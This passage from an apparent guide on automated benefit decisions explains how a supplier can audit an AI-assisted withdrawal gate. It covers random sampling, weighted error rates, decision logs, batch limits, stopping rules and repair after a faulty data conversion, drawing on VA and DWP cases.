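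The supplier should record that such a permission allows the estimate to lead to an offer but not to be used in any later withdrawal, and the gate enforces this limit. Without it, a file that the supplier acquired to help people could later be used to cut costs.

This doesn't help the 600 households that never reply. The supplier can pay for reminders, phone calls or visits from a local advice charity. It could also ask the government for a legal power to match benefit records and grant the discount automatically, which would be more accurate than using street averages. If the supplier had no right to hold the data, it can't use the data even to help customers, and some people will lose out as a result. An exception for good intentions would be hard to limit, because the supplier would judge its own intentions and the customers concerned usually wouldn't know that it had the data.

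## Auditing automated decisions and withdrawing permission to automate

The supplier's reviewers see only the cases that the gate sends them, so their records don't show how often it passes wrongful withdrawals. A manager may overlook this after a few months, when the reviewers have stopped many wrongful withdrawals and the gate seems to work. Suppose that, of 200 proposed withdrawals a day, the gate passes 180 that rely on employers' figures and sends 20 to review. If a fault raises the error rate among the passed cases from 1% to 5%, wrongful withdrawals rise from about two a day to nine, but the reviewers' records look the same as before.

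The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had this kind of blind spot when it began to automate evidence gathering for high blood pressure claims in December 2021. Software copied blood pressure readings and prescriptions onto a summary sheet, and staff decided the claim. *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (VA Office of Inspector General, 2023) reports that routine quality reviewers had checked only three of the first 183 decisions and found no errors. An internal check reported 100% accuracy for summary sheets that the inspectors found deficient. The inspectors sampled 60 of the claims themselves and found that 16 of the decisions (27%) were wrong.

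### Checking passed cases at random

After the gate has decided, the supplier's software should draw some of the passed cases at random, so that nobody can prepare for the check. An auditor then independently verifies each household's income. She sees the evidence and the scheme's rules, but not the agent's figure or recommendation. It also helps to mix in cases that reviewers decided, so that she doesn't know which ones the gate passed and can't assume those are fine.

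The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates errors in benefit payments in a similar way. For the financial year ending 2021, it sampled around 4,000 claims, checked its own records and then contacted the claimants, according to *Fraud and error in the benefit system for financial year ending 2021*. That was 0.02% of claimants, but a random sample's precision depends mainly on how many cases it contains, not on their share of the total.

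*Errors in disability cases for 'painful scars' resulted in overpayment* (Military Times, 2026) reports that inspectors projected errors in 17,900 of 47,300 VA decisions, including 920 that led to overpayments. The department objected that the inspectors had examined only 130 decisions and that just seven errors had affected payments, about 0.015% of all decisions. That percentage is seven divided by 47,300, so it counts every unexamined decision as correct. The inspectors' projected 920 overpayments are about 1.9% of all decisions. But the department was right that most of the errors did not change a payment, and an audit should count those errors separately from the ones that did.

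The supplier must also choose what to count as one decision. At a hearing in April 2026, a congressman pointed out that the VA's accuracy was 94% for individual medical issues but 83.31% for whole claims, as Government Executive (2026) reported. Both figures can be true, because a claim with three issues, each 94% likely to be right, is entirely right about 83% of the time (0.94³). One wrong figure is enough for a household to lose its discount, so the supplier should count each whole withdrawal as one decision.

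As with the review thresholds, it needs separate error rates for each data source and group. A simple random sample may contain very few people from a small group, so the supplier can audit more of them and correct for this afterwards:

overall error rate = Σ *w*ᵢ × (*e*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ).

Here *w*ᵢ is the group's share of all passed cases, *n*ᵢ the number audited and *e*ᵢ the number of errors among those audited. Suppose people with irregular earnings make up 5% of passed cases, and auditors find eight errors in 100 cases from this group and one in 100 from everyone else. The overall error rate is 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.35%. Pooling the two samples would give a misleading 4.5%.

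### What appeals can prove

The VA has since automated evidence gathering for many more conditions. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), an investigation on KSL, describes how the tool, Automated Decision Support, collects medical records, searches them for keywords and writes a summary. It orders another examination if it finds too little evidence, and a person then decides the claim. The investigation also reports employees' complaints that the tool makes mistakes.

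The investigation compares the tool's spread with evidence-gathering errors found on appeal. *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (Hennings, 2026) gives the number of higher-level reviews, in which a more senior official re-examines the same file.

| | Fiscal 2021 | Latest figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded errors in gathering evidence | About 66,000 | Over 329,000 (2026) | 5.0 times |
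| Higher-level reviews | 115,835 | 283,975 (2025) | 2.5 times |
| Share of reviewed decisions sent back | About 23% | 35% (2026) | 1.5 times |

The VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors. Its press secretary attributes the increase to a fourfold rise between 2020 and 2026 in the number of denials veterans appealed this way. More appeals would bring more errors to light, but at the 2021 ratio of errors to reviews, the 2025 volume would have produced only about 162,000 errors. Volume alone could explain 329,000 errors only if reviews had doubled again in 2026, and it would not explain why officials sent back a larger share.

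The share of appeals that reveal an error is also an unreliable measure of how accurate the original decisions were, because it depends on who appeals. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 denials are wrong. If 40 of the people wrongly denied appeal, along with 160 others, 20% of the appeals reveal an error. If better advice later persuades 80 of the 100 to appeal, along with the same 160 others, the share rises to 33%, although the original decisions are no worse.

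In the same years, a 2022 law also brought in many claims about toxic exposure. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026) reports that the department has lost 2,400 claims processors under the Trump administration and that staff describe heavy pressure to produce decisions. The published error counts don't separate human mistakes from the tool's. The appeals data show that a great many veterans' claims went forward without proper evidence, and they probably understate the number, because the VA records these errors only when someone appeals. They can't show the error rate for all decisions or how much of it the tool caused.

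The department's own random sample is a better kind of evidence about decisions as a whole, and its share of error-free claims rose from around 79% in 2024 to around 83%. But an audit director at the VA Office of Inspector General told NOTUS that the department uses a limited checklist and that the inspectors find more errors. The office also found that the checklist for automated survivor benefits claims was less rigorous than the one for manual claims.

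The early blood pressure audit doesn't settle whether the tool caused the wrong decisions, because the inspectors blamed them mainly on faulty guidance to staff and had no comparison group. A fair test would randomly assign similar claims to processing with or without the tool, then have auditors check both sets against the full rules without knowing which set used the tool. Sterling Thomas, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, called at a July hearing for reliable "ground-truth data" before the department applies more data science to the problem, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*.

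### The cost of being selected for review

Sending more cases to review burdens the people under review, even if it seems a cautious response to such uncertainty. The DWP is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose claims for its Targeted Case Reviews of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. Staff still make every decision about a claim, and the department says the reviews have saved £1.7 billion. International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* also reports that the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objects that only 21% of reviews identify payment errors.

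The Department for Work and Pensions' *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports 243,600 incorrect claims in 1,149,940 reviews over three years, which is the same percentage. The incorrect claims include underpayments, so some people gained from a review. But about 906,000 reviews found nothing wrong, nearly four times as many as found an error. If each review took the claimant two hours (an invented figure), people with correct claims would have spent about 1.8 million hours on them.

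The 21% is closer to a baseline for the trial, since the new model didn't produce it. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select these cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). If the model raised the share to 40%, only 1.5 people with correct claims would go through a review for each error found.

A higher share could still hide unfair selection. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against such systems, says that internal analyses of earlier DWP models found disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness. The department says the new trial has equality safeguards and that it must keep some selection criteria confidential to protect the benefit system.

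An algorithm that selects claims for review can also reinforce its own pattern of selection. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) describes an earlier system in which the DWP paused payment during a review and fed the outcome back into the algorithm. Suppose two groups both have a 5% error rate, but reviewers check 800 claims from the first and 200 from the second. They will find 40 errors in the first group and ten in the second. An algorithm that learned from the number of errors found would rate the first group as four times as risky and select even more of its members. Randomly chosen cases help to correct this because they reveal the error rate among people the algorithm would not have selected.

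For each group, the supplier should record who gets selected for review, how long each case takes and how many reviews find nothing. Its auditors can check with employers before asking households for documents.

### What to log

Auditors can find the cause of an error only if they can reconstruct the decision as it was on the day it was made. A customer's file may look quite different six months later.

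| Entry | What the supplier stores |
|---|---|
| Data version | The exact file or photo, with its hash and date of receipt |
| Labels | The trust label and permitted uses of each item at the time |
| Checks | Each result, and any warning that someone overrode, with the reason |
| Rule version | The versions of the gate's rules, the extraction and conversion software, and the language model |
| Recommendation | The agent's proposal in its original wording, and the item it relied on |
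| Reviewer | Who decided, their answers before and after seeing the agent's figure, and how long they had the evidence open |
| Outcome | The gate's decision, the notice to the customer, the date of effect, and any later correction with its cause |

With these entries, an engineer can rerun the same data through the same version of the gate and should get the same result. A language model may produce a different output when rerun, so the log has to contain its original output. When the gate excludes an item, the log should record the exclusion and the reason for it, but not the figure itself.

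Logs of human decisions also matter. The VA Office of Inspector General attributes unwarranted overrides in the department's claims software partly to unclear guidance on valid reasons for an override and partly to a lack of regular quality reviews. In another case, the VA Office of Inspector General (2025) reports that one official in Philadelphia authorised about 85,300 claims over at least three fiscal years, about 19 times the national average for the job. That is about 114 a day over three years, assuming 250 working days a year. A weekly count of approvals per person would have revealed this unusual volume much earlier.

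### Batch limits and delays

Audits take time, and a bad feed can produce thousands of withdrawals before anyone has the results. The supplier can limit the damage by capping the number of withdrawals that may rely on one source each day, and by waiting before each one takes effect. If the daily limit is *L*, the delay is *w* days and the supplier finds the fault after *t* days, the number of faulty withdrawals already in effect is at most

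*L* × max(0, *t* − *w*).

With a limit of 20 a day and a delay of 30 days, a fault that takes 40 days to find can affect at most 200 households. A fault found within 30 days affects none if the supplier cancels everything still waiting. The limit should be a little above the source's normal volume, because a much higher one has no effect until a feed has gone badly wrong. The delay is useful only if someone looks for errors during it, so the supplier should draw the audit sample and write to the customer when the delay starts.

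If a discount costs £25 a month, delaying 200 withdrawals a day by 30 days costs up to £5,000 a day. That is about as much as the harm from two or three wrongful withdrawals, using the earlier estimate of £2,000 each. A supplier with a very low error rate might reasonably choose a shorter delay, if the law allows it.

### Rules for stopping

The supplier should write down in advance what will end its permission to automate, because once an alarm has gone off, a manager with a savings target can find a reason to treat each error as an exception. In the VA's blood pressure project, problems with the summary sheets had been documented as early as January 2022, yet leaders did not question the later claim of 100% accuracy.

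These rules assume 50 audits of passed withdrawals a week. The numbers are examples.

| Trigger | What the gate does | Before automation resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Two errors with the same cause in one source, from audits or complaints | Stops withdrawals that rely on the source and cancels those still waiting | Someone fixes the cause and tests the fix on stored cases |
| Three or more errors in a week's audits | Sends every withdrawal of that type to review | Auditors explain the errors and complete a new clean audit |
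| Five errors in one group within three months, at twice the rate for other customers | Sends that group's cases to review | The group passes its own audit |
| Fewer than 40 of the 50 audits completed on time | Sends new cases to review | The auditors catch up |
| A new data source, model or rule version | Sends the affected cases to review | The change passes a first audit |

The gate applies these rules automatically, but only a person outside the team that benefits from the savings may restart automation. If the data is wrong, the gate stops the withdrawals, because reviewers would see the same wrong figure.

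The three-error rule is a compromise between false alarms and missed faults. If the true error rate is 1%, the rule would give a false alarm in about 1.4% of weeks, or roughly once every 17 months. It would trigger in 89% of weeks if the rate is 10%, but in only 46% if the rate is 5%, so a moderate fault could easily last a few weeks. The rule can also miss a serious fault in a small source, so the table has a separate rule for errors with the same cause.

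### A faulty conversion and its repair

Suppose a payroll firm sends the supplier monthly pay figures for several employers. On 1 May the supplier updates its conversion software. The new version misreads a column headed "period" and treats the firm's monthly figures as four-weekly, so it multiplies them by 13 instead of 12. Someone who earns £1,600 a month, or £19,200 a year, now appears to earn £20,800, which is over the £20,000 limit. The gate compares this with that person's pay for the year so far, but it flags only gaps above 10%, and this one is 8.3%. The supplier had also skipped the review its rules require for a new version, because the update looked minor.

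Ten withdrawals a day rely on this firm's figures, and two of them are wrong. If the usual 1% of the other 170 passed cases are wrong, the overall error rate is about 2.1%, below the 2.5% threshold. A few customers complain in May, and staff correct each account without recording a cause. Auditors find one error in late May and another on 9 June, and notice that both came from multiplying monthly pay by 13. The gate then stops all withdrawals that rely on the firm's figures. If staff had logged the causes of the complaints, the gate would have stopped these withdrawals in May.

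By then the agent has proposed about 400 withdrawals from these figures, around 80 of them wrong. Because of the 30-day delay, only the 100 from the first ten days have taken effect. The gate cancels the other 300, and the supplier repairs the rest as follows:

1. It searches the log for every decision that used the faulty software version, from the day of its release and not from the first complaint. The search includes other payroll firms whose files have the same column.
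2. It follows the wrong incomes to wherever the software has stored them, and looks for later decisions that used them, such as refused renewals or debts passed to a collector.
3. It restores all 100 discounts at once, before working out which 20 or so were wrongful. An extra month for the other 80 households costs £2,000, about the harm of one wrongful withdrawal.
4. It recalculates each income from the stored original and verifies the cases in which the original is missing or unclear.
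5. It refunds the households it wronged, recalls any debts and tells them what happened, without requiring them to apply.
6. It audits a random sample of the decisions that the search left out, in case the fault was wider than it seemed.

Repairs are much slower when an organisation can't easily tell which decisions a fault affected. The DWP has promised to correct the cases of 26,000 carers whom it wrongly recorded as overpaid because its own guidance was flawed. It will have to review 200,000 cases to find them, which will take around two years, according to Wired-Gov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*.

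The VA faces a similar task because an old computer system wrongly closed veterans' appeals without telling them. U.S. Medicine's *AI helps VA decrease claims backlogs* reports that, under a proposed settlement, the VA would automatically audit 28,558 files, and nearly 65,000 more people could ask for a review. The second group is likely to get less help, because people who never learned that the system had closed their appeals may not know to ask.
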